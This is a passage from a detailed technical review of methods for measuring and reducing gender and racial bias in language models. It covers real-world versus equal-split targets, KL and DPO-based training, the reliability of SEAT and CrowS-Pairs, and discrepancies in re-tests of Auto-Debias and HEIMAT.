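*Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) distinguishes a normative target, under which every occupation should be close to an even gender split, from a descriptive target taken from national statistics. The paper argues for reporting both because most earlier work considered only equality, while a realistic description of society includes gender disparities.

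Supporters of equality focus on how a model's output affects its readers. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, say that educational texts, for example, should represent all genders equally. They warn that copying real-world proportions can reinforce existing inequities and harm minority groups. A story generator that makes 96% of builders men may match the present workforce, but a girl who reads its stories will rarely encounter a female builder.

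Supporters of real-world targets care about accuracy. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, point out that computer scientists usually count any departure from 50–50 as bias, whereas psychologists regard a model that reflects reality as accurate. They argue that a model that doesn't reflect reality is likely to mislead its users, and that an equal distribution is undesirable in medicine, where biological differences between groups matter. They also acknowledge that real-world figures often reflect systemic inequality, so developers should justify using them case by case.

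Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, make a related argument against treating groups identically. Compulsory military service in the United States applies only to men, so a model that gives the same answer for both men and women is wrong about the law. Across ten models and 16,000 questions, they found that recognising such differences is a separate dimension of fairness, and that existing debiasing methods may make models worse at it. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may recognise the relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. Asking models to identify the differences before deciding improved their answers on four benchmarks.

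These are good reasons for a model to know about group differences, but weaker reasons to set statistical targets for its pronouns. A model can correctly answer that 92% of dental assistants in the United States are women and still use "he" in half of its stories about them. Matching pronoun probabilities to the workforce does not enable a model to give that figure when a user asks for it.

A real-world target also needs outside data, because a model's predictions don't reliably reflect society. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021) found that GPT-2 reflected the gender and ethnic make-up of most occupations in US labour data, and that where it differed from the data, it tended towards gender parity. However, *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) found that later models' choices matched people's beliefs about occupations more closely than they matched the actual statistics.

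Even a partial match with the statistics can be accidental. Touileb and colleagues counted how often a model put an occupation in the same category as the census (mostly female, mostly male or balanced). The large version of RoBERTa matched the census on 34.56% of British occupations. All of the matches were female-dominated jobs, and the model would have scored the same by classing every job as mostly female.

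### A loss with a target

Shrestha and Srinivasan built a loss that works with either target. They took 225 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2024 figures: 90 where women are at most 30% of workers, 90 where they are at least 70%, and 45 where they are between 45% and 55%. They trained on 146 of these occupations and tested on 45 others, using different sentence frames. They shortened the job titles to help the models recognise them, so "Railroad conductors and yardmasters" became "conductor". That word can also mean an orchestra conductor, so the railway statistics may be the wrong target for it.

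For masked models, they use the same correction for priors as Kurita and colleagues. They add up the corrected ratios over 11 pairs of gender words and several sentences, then rescale the male and female totals so they sum to 1. In the example from the first section, the ratios were 1.5 for "he" and 0.6 for "she", so the male share is 1.5/2.1, or 71%.

This share is not directly comparable with a labour statistic. Before the correction, "he" had a probability of 0.30 and "she" 0.06, so the model would produce "he" in 83% of the cases where it used either pronoun. If 71% of the people in that job were men, the model would get a perfect score while overrepresenting them. If the target were equal shares, the model could likewise get a perfect score while generally favouring "he".

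The bias score for a job is half the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model's:

$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{g} p_{\text{target}}(g) \ln \frac{p_{\text{target}}(g)}{p_{\text{model}}(g)}$$

Suppose the model's split for dental assistants is 30% men and 70% women. Its bias score is 0.044 against an even target and 0.073 against the actual figures of 8% and 92%. A model with an even split would score 0 against the even target but 0.207 against the actual figures, so debiasing towards one target can increase the bias measured against the other.

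For equality, Shrestha and Srinivasan simply minimise the average of *D*. For real-world targets, they found that male-dominated jobs started further from their targets than the others and could dominate the training. They therefore designed a weighted adaptive loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{c \in B} \lambda_c \, \frac{L_c}{\mu_c + \alpha_c}$$

Each batch contains jobs from only one category, and the sum runs over the batches *B*. The terms work as follows:

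- *L<sub>c</sub>* is the average bias score in the current batch from category *c*.
- *μ<sub>c</sub>* is a running average of that category's scores, updated as β times the old average plus (1 − β) times *L<sub>c</sub>*. Dividing by it puts the categories on a common scale.
- *α<sub>c</sub>* is a small constant, 0.000001 for categories far from their targets and 0.00001 for the others. It is meant to allow larger updates where the error is larger.
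- *λ<sub>c</sub>* is a weight meant to slow down training on categories whose scores vary a lot. It is proportional to *μ<sub>c</sub>*/(1 + variance), but has a minimum of 0.8 for categories far from their targets and 1.0 for the others, and a maximum of 1.5.

Suppose β = 0.6, the average for male-dominated jobs was 0.20, and the new batch scores 0.30. The updated average is 0.24, and the quotient is 0.30/0.24 = 1.25. If the average for female-dominated jobs was 0.02 and their batch scores 0.03, the quotient is also 1.25. The two categories now count about equally, although male-dominated jobs are ten times further from their target.

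The other two terms seem to have little effect. *λ<sub>c</sub>* rises above its minimum only if the running average exceeds about 0.8, but the highest average that Shrestha and Srinivasan report for any category is 0.27. The weight therefore almost certainly stays at 0.8 or 1.0, whatever the variance. With a running average of 0.02, *α<sub>c</sub>* changes the quotient by at most 0.05%. Leaving out *α<sub>c</sub>* appeared to protect the large BERT model's language ability, but that version also trained for three epochs instead of six, which more likely explains the difference.

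For masked models, they also add a language-modelling loss. The table shows how much the overall bias score fell on the test jobs:

| Model | Even target, plain KL | Real-world target, plain KL | Real-world target, weighted adaptive | Weighted adaptive with language loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 99.6% | 63.9% | 66.4% | 59.8% |
| BERT, base | 99.5% | 64.9% | 67.3% | 66.9% |
| BERT, large | 99.4% | 60.6% | 59.9% | 64.6% |

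Shrestha and Srinivasan summarise their results as near-complete mitigation of bias under equality and a 30 to 75% reduction under real-world targets. That range fits most job categories, but in the base version of BERT the score for female-dominated jobs fell by only 2.3%. The adaptive loss improved the overall result by less than three points in two models and made it slightly worse in the third. Its main benefit was to make the improvement more even across categories. In DistilBERT, it reduced the score for female-dominated jobs by 57.0%, compared with 43.2% for the plain loss.

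Equality is a much easier target than real-world proportions, because the answer is the same for every job and a model can reach it by ignoring the job. To match real-world proportions, the model has to estimate a different figure for each unseen test job. Damaged models can also score well when the target is equality, as they did on StereoSet. AttenD, an earlier method that evens out the network's attention to different group words, reduced the bias score by 98.9% on DistilBERT, 99.7% on BERT-base and 95.9% on BERT-large. But in the two smaller models, it raised the average loss on hidden words from about 0.5 to 10.8, which is worse than giving every word in the vocabulary the same probability. Training with the plain KL loss raised the loss on hidden words by 2 to 15%.

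### Is "no bias" a property of the model or of the score?

Shrestha and Srinivasan also tested five autoregressive models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. With equality as the target, the bias scores were between 0.0004 and 0.002, and Shrestha and Srinivasan concluded that these models show no bias. With real-world targets, the scores were about 0.12. Training two Llama models with the weighted adaptive loss reduced the scores for male- and female-dominated jobs by 50 to 62%.

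The finding under equality may result from how they score these models. They compute the loss of a complete sentence for each gender word, such as "he started a career as a nurse" and "she started a career as a nurse", and convert each loss into a weight, exp(−loss). They took the sentence loss from *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023), which tested whether models use a person's stated pronouns. But *MISGENDERED* only checked which pronoun gave the lowest loss and never turned the losses into proportions.

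That conversion matters because a sentence loss is usually an average over all the words. Shrestha and Srinivasan do not specify the average, but they note that their loss reflects perplexity, which is calculated from it. If a sentence has *N* words, the ratio between the two weights is then

$$\frac{e^{-\text{loss(she)}}}{e^{-\text{loss(he)}}} = \left( \frac{p(\text{she sentence})}{p(\text{he sentence})} \right)^{1/N}$$

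Suppose the sentence with "she" is nine times as probable, a 90–10 split. With eight words, the ratio of the weights is the eighth root of nine, or 1.32, so the split becomes 57–43 and the bias score under equality drops from 0.255 to 0.005. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters has a score of 0.0008, which corresponds to a split of about 53–47. Over eight words, that could mean one sentence is 2.5 times as probable as the other.

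The real-world scores fit this explanation. A model that always answered 50–50 would score 0.184 on a job in which 10% of workers are women. The five models scored between 0.164 and 0.199 on male-dominated jobs, and their overall scores were nearly identical, from 0.116 to 0.123. The three masked models, which Shrestha and Srinivasan scored differently, ranged from 0.076 to 0.136. It would be odd for models of such different sizes from two companies to have the same social bias, but a score that compresses every prediction towards 50–50 would produce nearly identical results.

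If the explanation is right, it also affects the training results. To reach the 92% target for dental assistants, the weight for "she" has to be 11.5 times the weight for "he". For an eight-word sentence, the version about a woman would then have to be about 300 million times as probable as the version about a man, and the model would practically never write "he". Shrestha and Srinivasan left open-ended generation for later work, so they did not check what their retrained models write.

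Tests that look at the gender word directly do find a bias. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words as the continuation. A female word was about a third as probable as a male one, averaged over the occupations on a logarithmic scale. Jiang and colleagues examined the probabilities of "male" and "female" in the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had appeared unbiased. On average, these were 0.30 away from an even split for British occupations and 0.26 for American ones. They asked the model for the gender outright, and wording can change such results, but a difference this large is hard to reconcile with "no bias".

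### Matching a target over repeated answers

A probability of 50% for each gender should mean that half of a model's answers are about women. To test this, Jiang and colleagues wrote 100 versions of a prompt for each of 25 British and 14 American occupations and recorded the gender in each reply. Their measure is the average difference between the observed and target proportions. If the target is 50% and 84% of the replies are "male", the error is 0.34.

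None of the four models that Jiang and colleagues tested matched either target. The three larger models were closer to the real-world figures but tended to exaggerate the imbalances. Women make up 21% of software developers in the United States, but in their example an untrained model answered "female" only 8% of the time. Stating the desired proportions in the prompt did not reliably help, perhaps because the model generates each reply without access to its previous ones.

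Their training method adds a steering token for each gender, which the model produces before its reply. The model first samples a token and then writes an answer to fit it. One part of the loss controls how often each token appears:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{target}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}\right)$$

where both distributions cover only the steering tokens. If the target is 96% men and the model gives the male token a probability of 70%, this loss is 0.22, and it reaches zero when the model's figure is also 96%.

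The other part, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), makes the reply agree with the token. Let *R* be the logarithm of a reply's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original one, and let *z*<sub>0</sub> be a baseline for how far the model has moved overall. With the researchers' settings, the loss for a desirable reply and an undesirable one is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \left[1 - \sigma(\beta(R_{\text{good}} - z_0))\right] + \left[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - R_{\text{bad}}))\right]$$

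where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the desirable reply becomes more probable and the undesirable one less so. It compares each of them with the baseline instead of with the other. The total loss is the sum of the KL and KTO parts.

The errors for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters were:

| Method | UK, real-world | UK, even | US, real-world | US, even |
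|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.146 | 0.342 | 0.131 | 0.356 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.220 | 0.203 | 0.229 | 0.237 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.129 | 0.052 | 0.147 | 0.049 |
| DPO | 0.178 | 0.500 | 0.147 | 0.500 |
| KL and KTO | 0.114 | 0.076 | 0.108 | 0.091 |

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard way to train chat models, learns from pairs of replies in which one is preferred. When the target was an even gender split, its error was 0.500, the worst possible value, for all four models. For each occupation, every reply gave the same gender. Jiang and colleagues explain that DPO pushes a model towards a single best response, which is wrong when the goal is a mixture.

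The mathematics of DPO shows why. Its loss for a pair is

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta(R_{\text{preferred}} - R_{\text{rejected}})\right)$$

Suppose a share *q* of the training pairs prefers a male reply to a female one. If all male replies are alike and all female replies are alike, the average loss is lowest when training has multiplied the original odds of a male reply by

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

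For a target of 96% men and a β of 0.1, a common setting, the factor is 24¹⁰, or about 60 trillion. DPO treats the proportion as the strength of a preference, so a large majority in the data becomes near certainty in the model. With exactly balanced pairs, the factor is 1 and the model should keep its original skew, so the formula alone does not explain the collapse on even targets. But it does show how sensitive the training is to small imbalances. If a model effectively learned from a 55–45 mixture, its odds would change by a factor of seven.

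DPO looks better on real-world targets only because many occupations are heavily skewed toward one gender. A model that always answers "male" for an occupation that is 96% men has an error of 0.04.

Ordinary fine-tuning on replies in the desired proportions was a strong baseline, and for Llama 3.1 it beat the new method on both 50/50 gender targets. This makes sense because next-word training already minimises the KL divergence from the training data to the model. Across all six datasets, which also covered race and sentiment, the new method had the lowest average error for each model, ranging from 0.082 to 0.116, compared with 0.102 to 0.142 for ordinary fine-tuning.

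The new method still improved control over sentiment in longer texts. When Jiang and colleagues asked for stories about people in each occupation, it reduced Llama 3.1's error on sentiment from 0.35 to 0.22. However, no method controlled the characters' gender well. For British jobs with an even target, Llama 3.1's error was 0.36 both without training and with the new method. The researchers suspect that a model's existing associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as the text gets longer.

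## How much the method reduced bias, and what re-tests found

In 2022, Guo and colleagues tested Auto-Debias for bias with SEAT, which compares sentence vectors, and CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities of more and less stereotyped sentences. They used GLUE to check whether debiasing had harmed the models' language understanding. Later studies repeated some of these tests and did not always find an improvement.

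### The results of 2022

Guo and colleagues debiased three masked language models for gender, five times each, and averaged the scores:

| Model | SEAT, average effect (ideal 0) | CrowS-Pairs, gender (ideal 50) | CoLA, grammar task (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.35 → 0.14 | 57.63 → 54.92 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| ALBERT | 0.28 → 0.18 | 56.87 → 47.86 | 0.59 → 0.58 |
| RoBERTa | 0.67 → 0.20 | 54.96 → 49.77 | 0.52 → 0.46 |

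Each model's SEAT average covers six subtests, and across the three models, 15 of the 18 effects moved closer to zero. The largest change was in RoBERTa, whose association of male names with careers and female names with family fell from 1.61 to 0.16. On BERT, the closest competitor was FairFil, with an average of 0.15, but Guo and colleagues took that figure from FairFil's own paper, so their method's lead of 0.01 means little.

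On the CrowS-Pairs sentence pairs that express a stereotype, ALBERT's score dropped from 54.72 to 43.58, below the ideal of 50. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method over-corrected.

The race experiment used five SEAT subtests that compare European American and African American names and terms. ALBERT's average fell from 0.46 to 0.17, and all five subtests improved, though this was a smaller version of ALBERT than in the gender experiment. BERT's average fell only from 0.23 to 0.18, and one subtest got worse, from −0.10 to 0.25. The researchers left out RoBERTa because its average was already 0.05, and they reported no CrowS-Pairs scores for race.

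Most GLUE scores changed by 0.02 or less. The main exceptions were RoBERTa's drop on CoLA and ALBERT's drop from 0.55 to 0.47 on WNLI, a small test of what pronouns refer to. Guo and colleagues suggest that changing word probabilities through prompts may damage a model's knowledge of grammar. If so, it is unclear why BERT and ALBERT lost only 0.01 on CoLA after the same kind of training.

### A re-test with the released code

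*Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer*, the 2023 paper that introduced CCPA, includes a re-test of Auto-Debias. The researchers ran the code that Guo and colleagues had provided on BERT, with these results for gender:

| Test | BERT | BERT with Auto-Debias |
|---|---|---|
| SEAT, average effect (ideal 0) | 0.621 | 0.671 |
| CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | 57.86 | 52.83 |
| StereoSet stereotype score (ideal 50) | 60.28 | 57.33 |
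| StereoSet language score (ideal 100) | 84.17 | 81.76 |
| GLUE average (ideal 100) | 79.24 | 77.42 |

Scores improved on the two tests that use word probabilities, but the average SEAT score got slightly worse. That average combines large changes in both directions. The association of names with career and family fell from 0.932 to 0.373, while the association of gendered terms with mathematics and the arts went from −0.124 to 0.745.

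The re-test also includes the StereoSet language score, which the original paper lacks. This score fell by 2.4 points, so some of the drop in the stereotype score could come from a slightly weaker language model. The combined ICAT score still rose from 66.86 to 69.78.

Almost all of the drop in the GLUE average comes from WNLI, which has only 71 items in the set that researchers usually report. The model's correct answers on it fell from 40 to 29. The average of the other eight tasks went from 82.1 to 82.0. The CoLA score rose slightly, from 56.78 to 57.01, so the re-test found no damage to BERT's grammar.

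### One BERT, two SEAT scores

Before any debiasing, the same version of BERT had an average effect of 0.35 in one paper and 0.621 in the other. The most likely reason is that the researchers represented sentences differently. BERT produces a vector for every word or word fragment, but SEAT needs a single vector for the whole sentence.

He and colleagues took the vector of the special marker at the start of every BERT input and passed it through one more layer. Their six effect sizes for plain BERT match those of Guo and colleagues after rounding, so both groups almost certainly used this vector. The higher scores also appear, with tiny differences, in Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. Meade and colleagues average the vectors of all the words in a sentence for two of the debiasing methods they survey, and they probably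 did the same for SEAT.

| Gender subtest | He and colleagues | Meade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Names, career and family | 0.477 | 0.931 |
| Terms, career and family | 0.108 | 0.090 |
| Terms, mathematics and arts | 0.253 | −0.124 |
| Names, mathematics and arts | 0.254 | 0.937 |
| Terms, science and arts | 0.399 | 0.783 |
| Names, science and arts | 0.636 | 0.858 |
| Average size | 0.354 | 0.620 |

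BERT's apparent gender bias is nearly twice as large with one type of sentence vector as with the other, and one effect reverses sign, though neither type is obviously the right one. SEAT scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same type of vector.

Two explanations remain for the failed re-test. Auto-Debias may reduce the association in one vector but not the other, or the researchers' run may have produced a different model from the original. Scoring a single debiased model with both vectors would help tell these explanations apart.

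Mixing the two kinds of score can make a method appear to reduce bias when it actually increased the measured effect. He et al. found that their own method, MABEL, raised BERT's average SEAT effect from 0.354 to 0.499. The CCPA study copied the 0.499 into a table where plain BERT has 0.621, so MABEL appears to reduce the effect.

The choice of vector may also have affected which models Guo and colleagues tested. They skipped RoBERTa's racial bias because the average effect was 0.05. In Meade and colleagues' results, RoBERTa's average effect on the same five subtests is about 0.32, and two of the effects are statistically significant.

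SEAT scores also vary between training runs. When He and colleagues trained MABEL three times, its average effect size had a standard deviation of 0.090. On the subtest that uses terms for mathematics and the arts, the mean was 0.479 and the standard deviation was 0.488. They left SEAT out of their main results because earlier research had found it unreliable.

Meade and colleagues also had doubts because SEAT detected no significant gender bias in GPT-2, although the model preferred the stereotyped option in 62.65% of StereoSet's gender examples. All four debiasing methods they could test with SEAT increased GPT-2's average effect size.

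### Sampling error in CrowS-Pairs

CrowS-Pairs contains a small sample of the stereotyped sentences that people could write. Other crowdworkers would have written other sentences, and the same model would have received a somewhat different score. If a model prefers the more stereotyped sentence in a share *p* of *n* pairs, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

He and colleagues count 266 gender examples, while the percentages Guo and colleagues report for the original models are consistent with 262. Either count gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 52 to 64 for BERT's original score of 57.63 and about 49 to 61 for its debiased score of 54.92.

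BERT's improvement of 2.7 points amounts to about seven pairs and is smaller than one standard error. If each score came from a separate set of sentences, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.3 points. By that estimate, only ALBERT's change of 9.0 points reaches about two standard errors, and RoBERTa's change of 5.2 points is not clearly distinguishable from chance.

But both versions of a model judge the same sentence pairs, so a paired analysis could be more sensitive. It looks only at the pairs on which the model's preference changed. Suppose seven pairs switched from the more stereotyped sentence to the less stereotyped one, and none switched back. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a result this one-sided would occur only 1.6% of the time. If 21 pairs switched one way and 14 the other, the net change would still be seven, but a result at least this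 uneven would occur about 30% of the time. Guo and colleagues published only the overall percentages, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to what happened.

Averaging over five training runs reduces the variation that comes from training, but it does not remove this error, because every run uses the same sentences. The training variation was modest for MABEL, with a standard deviation of 0.77 points over three runs, but larger for FairFil, at 3.43 points.

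The CCPA re-test seems to have used even fewer pairs. Its CrowS-Pairs scores are consistent with a total of 159 pairs, the number that express a gender stereotype. If the researchers scored only those, their 52.83 for Auto-Debias agrees well with the 52.64 that Guo and colleagues found on the same part of the test. With 159 pairs, the standard error is about 4 points, and the improvement from 57.86 to 52.83 is a difference of eight pairs. Researchers would need about 2,500 pairs to reduce the standard error to 1 point.

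### Which scores did the HEIMAT study copy?

Lan and colleagues compared HEIMAT, their 2026 method, with Auto-Debias and a dozen others. Their table gives Auto-Debias a CrowS-Pairs score of 65.05 for race, which is worse than the 58.12 listed for plain BERT. An appendix states that they ran the other methods with default settings, but many of the numbers match earlier papers exactly:

| Score for BERT with Auto-Debias | Value | Identical to |
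|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 54.92 | the original paper |
| StereoSet, gender | 57.33 | the CCPA re-test |
| SEAT, gender | 0.671 | the CCPA re-test |
| GLUE, all nine tasks | average 77.42 | the CCPA re-test |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 65.05 | neither paper |
| StereoSet, race | 54.02 | neither paper |
| SEAT, race | 0.663 | neither paper |

Lan and colleagues must have copied at least some of these results, because a new run is very unlikely to reproduce nine GLUE scores to two decimal places. The race scores may come from their own run or from another paper.

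The baseline of 58.12 is also doubtful. The table's CrowS-Pairs race scores for five other methods match those of Meade and colleagues, who report 62.33 for plain BERT. If Auto-Debias's 65.05 came from the same scoring procedure, the score rose by 2.7 points, not 6.9. With about 515 race pairs, each score has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so a 2.7-point rise is weak evidence that Auto-Debias made racial bias worse and no evidence that it reduced the bias.

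The table also lists a StereoSet gender score of 67.25 for INLP, a method that removes information about the group from a model's vectors. Meade and colleagues reported 57.25, so one digit is probably wrong. Lan and colleagues say they used GPT-2 medium, but their CrowS-Pairs scores for plain GPT-2 and several debiased versions match those Meade and colleagues got with GPT-2 small.

A method that helps with gender may not help with race. Meade and colleagues tested five methods, not including Auto-Debias, on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. INLP improved BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for gender from 57.25 to 51.15 but worsened its score for race from 62.33 to 67.96. Only two of the five methods lowered BERT's racial stereotype score on StereoSet.

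The most consistent method in the survey was Self-Debias, which also uses prompts. It puts a sentence such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender" in front of the input and identifies which words become more probable. It then lowers the probability of those words in the normal output. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't produce a debiased model that developers can fine-tune. Most of the other methods made the models worse at predicting text, so Meade and colleagues questioned whether the better bias scores reflected real debiasing.

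### HEIMAT's own results

Lan and colleagues tested HEIMAT on five English models. They give StereoSet scores for three of them:

| Model | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, race | StereoSet, gender | StereoSet, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 58.01 → 50.00 | 58.12 → 47.48 | 60.28 → 52.67 | 57.03 → 53.74 |
| ALBERT, base | 57.25 → 54.25 | 51.36 → 53.49 | | |
| TinyBERT | 50.76 → 48.09 | 68.22 → 45.74 | | |
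| GPT-2, medium | 56.87 → 52.52 | 59.69 → 53.31 | 65.58 → 54.08 | 61.63 → 54.60 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 60.30 → 54.07 | 67.60 → 55.64 | 70.60 → 55.45 | 63.00 → 53.17 |

BERT's average SEAT effect also fell, from 0.621 to 0.183 for gender and from 0.716 to 0.237 for race. Of the 16 scores in the table, 14 moved closer to 50. The exceptions were ALBERT's score for race and TinyBERT's for gender. This is stronger evidence than the original results for Auto-Debias, because the improvement appears on several tests and in two autoregressive models. Several race scores changed by more than 10 points, which is hard to attribute to sampling error.

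BERT's perfect score of 50.00 for gender is less remarkable than it looks, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44 to 56. Meade and colleagues also stress that a score of 50 does not show that a model is unbiased. Lan and colleagues give only one score for each model and do not report how much scores vary between training runs.

They debiased the models only for gender and race, and argue that the effect carried over to other kinds of bias. For BERT, the evidence is mixed. The religion score moved closer to 50, from 71.39 to 43.81, but the age score moved further away, from 55.23 to 63.22, as did the nationality score, from 62.94 to 64.15. Some of these categories are very small. Religion has 105 pairs, and its score has a standard error of about 5 points.

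In French, FrALBERT's race score improved from 56.74 to 50.65, whereas CamemBERT's had moved further from 50. FrALBERT's gender score barely changed, from 47.66 to 47.98.

Lan and colleagues also show how Llama 2 continued an opening about a Black man on a Sunday, before and after debiasing. The original model wrote that a white police officer had killed him, while the debiased model wrote that he was in a coma after a serious accident. They see this as a sign of a weaker link between race and violence, but one pair of texts cannot establish that, and the man is seriously harmed in both.

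### Bias after further training

Developers usually fine-tune a model like BERT before they use it, and this can undo the debiasing. He and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Masahiro Kaneko and others, which found that debiased models can relearn social biases during ordinary fine-tuning. Their own results fit this finding. They trained BERT to identify which of 28 occupations a biography describes, then compared how often the model was right about men and about women in each occupation. The table gives the root mean square of these differences, in percentage points:

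| Model | Only the output layer trained | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 20.0 | 14.4 |
| BERT with Sent-Debias | 19.5 | 14.4 |
| BERT with Context-Debias | 21.4 | 13.7 |
| BERT with FairFil | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| BERT with MABEL | 15.9 | 13.2 |

When the debiased network stayed fixed, MABEL's gap was 4.1 points smaller than plain BERT's. Training the whole network reduced this advantage to 1.2 points. Plain BERT's own gap also shrank, so relearned bias explains only part of the reduction.

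Some gains last longer, including one that He and colleagues found when they also trained the models to work out whom a pronoun refers to and tested them on WinoBias. On the harder sentences, which require knowledge of the world, plain BERT scored 32.8 points higher when the right answer fitted a stereotype than when it went against one. With MABEL, the difference was 23.7 points.

Whether debiasing appears to survive can also depend on the test. In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) debiased BERT in two ways. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) trains the model further on text with swapped gender words, and dropout debiasing randomly switches off more of the network during further training. They then fine-tuned the models on either Jigsaw, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, or RtGender, a set of posts labelled with their author's gender, along with replies. The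 SEAT figures below average the magnitudes of the six effects the paper reports.

| BERT version | CrowS-Pairs: before | after Jigsaw | after RtGender | SEAT: before | after Jigsaw | after RtGender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not debiased | 57.25 | 51.91 | 56.11 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| CDA | 55.34 | 42.37 | 47.71 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.06 |
| Dropout | 55.73 | 48.09 | 41.98 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

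After training on RtGender, the CDA model looks better than the undebiased one on CrowS-Pairs and far worse on SEAT. The two models also differed in accuracy on the new task (74.7% and 57.0%), which makes them harder to compare.

Jeoung and Diesner treat a lower CrowS-Pairs score as a sign of less bias and conclude that the models stayed debiased after further training. The ideal score is 50, so the CDA model's 42.37 after training on Jigsaw is worse than the undebiased model's 51.91.

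Fine-tuning for classification may also have damaged the models' word predictions, which CrowS-Pairs relies on. In a separate experiment, apparently on GPT-2, Jeoung and Diesner replaced the profession in prompts like "The engineer said that" with a gendered word like "woman" and measured how much this changed the odds of "she" against "he". The average effect fell from 2.87 before fine-tuning to 0.12 after fine-tuning on Jigsaw. A model that barely uses "woman" to predict "she" could score near 50 on CrowS-Pairs without having become fairer.

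Neither study fine-tuned Auto-Debias models. Lan and colleagues report GLUE results for fine-tuned HEIMAT and Auto-Debias models, which they either produced themselves or copied, but they did not measure bias on any downstream task. It is therefore unclear how much of either method's improvement would remain in a finished classifier.

### Performance on other tasks

In the survey by Meade and colleagues, debiasing had little effect on GLUE scores. Plain BERT averaged 77.74, and the four debiased versions ranged from 76.28 to 77.81. Meade and colleagues suggest that even if debiasing removes something a model needs for a task, fine-tuning helps the model relearn it. Fine-tuning can also bring back bias.

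A stable average can hide larger changes in individual tasks. For ALBERT, Lan and colleagues report that the score on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, was 85.38 for the original model and 79.25 with Auto-Debias. MNLI has nearly 10,000 items, so the six-point drop is too large to be due to chance, though it could be a misprint. Guo and colleagues, using a larger ALBERT, had earlier found a drop of at most one point. Lan and colleagues' GLUE average still rises from 78.42 to 79.88, because correct answers on WNLI, a very small task, went from 28 to 39. Without WNLI, the average falls from 83.3 to 83.0.

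GLUE may also underestimate the damage because many of its sentences have nothing to do with gender. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, scored sentences with female, male and occupational words separately. They tested BERT with CDA, dropout debiasing and Context-Debias, the method that Yang and colleagues call DPCE. Some of the changes in score, in points, were:

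| Task and method | All sentences | Sentences with female words |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA, CDA | −1.36 | −3.42 |
| CoLA, Context-Debias | −0.32 | −0.86 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B), CDA | −1.01 | −1.95 |
| Film reviews (SST-2), CDA | −0.11 | −0.81 |
| Film reviews (SST-2), dropout | +0.45 | +0.20 |

In all 27 combinations of task and method, the result was worse on sentences with female words than on the full set. Most of the differences are small. The drop of 0.81 points on film reviews, for example, corresponds to one or two of 187 sentences. The consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single figure, but the 27 comparisons are not independent because the three methods were tested on the same sentences.

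The word counts also need checking, because Kaneko and colleagues report male words in all 71 WNLI items and 98% of the 5,463 items in QNLI, a question-answering task. These shares are implausibly high, and the program may have counted the "he" inside "the". If it made similar mistakes with female words, such as counting the "her" inside "there", the subset contains many sentences unrelated to gender, and the real effect on sentences about women could be larger.

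In a further experiment, Kaneko and colleagues swapped the gender words in a growing share of the CDA training sentences. As the share grew, performance fell on sentences with gender or occupation words in the three largest tasks. Some of this loss may come from CDA itself, which swaps words without regard to context and can turn "She gets pregnant" into "He gets pregnant". Auto-Debias does not train on such sentences, but its published GLUE scores combine all the sentences in each task, so a loss mainly on sentences about women might not show up in them.

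## Three ways a prompt-based test can mislead

Adding sentences to a test reduces its sampling error, but not an error that affects every sentence in the same way. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, describe three measurement biases of this kind in fill-in-the-blank tests. They tested factual knowledge, not social bias, so their figures do not show how wrong a bias score may be. But bias tests also rely on what a model predicts for a blank, so all three problems can arise in them too.

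### Confounders and backdoor paths

The analysis uses causal graphs, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Ice-cream sales and burglaries, for example, may both rise in hot weather:

ice-cream sales ← temperature → burglaries

Temperature is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither affects the other. The route through temperature is a backdoor path. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses this term for a non-causal path that starts with an arrow pointing into the supposed cause, here ice-cream sales.

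Suppose a town has six burglaries on every hot day and four on every cool day. If 80% of the days with high ice-cream sales are hot, but only 20% of the days with low sales are, the averages are 5.6 and 4.4 burglaries, and ice cream seems to promote crime. To correct this, an analyst compares high and low sales at each temperature and then averages the results, giving each temperature the same weight in both groups. If hot and cool days count equally, both averages are 5. The general formula is

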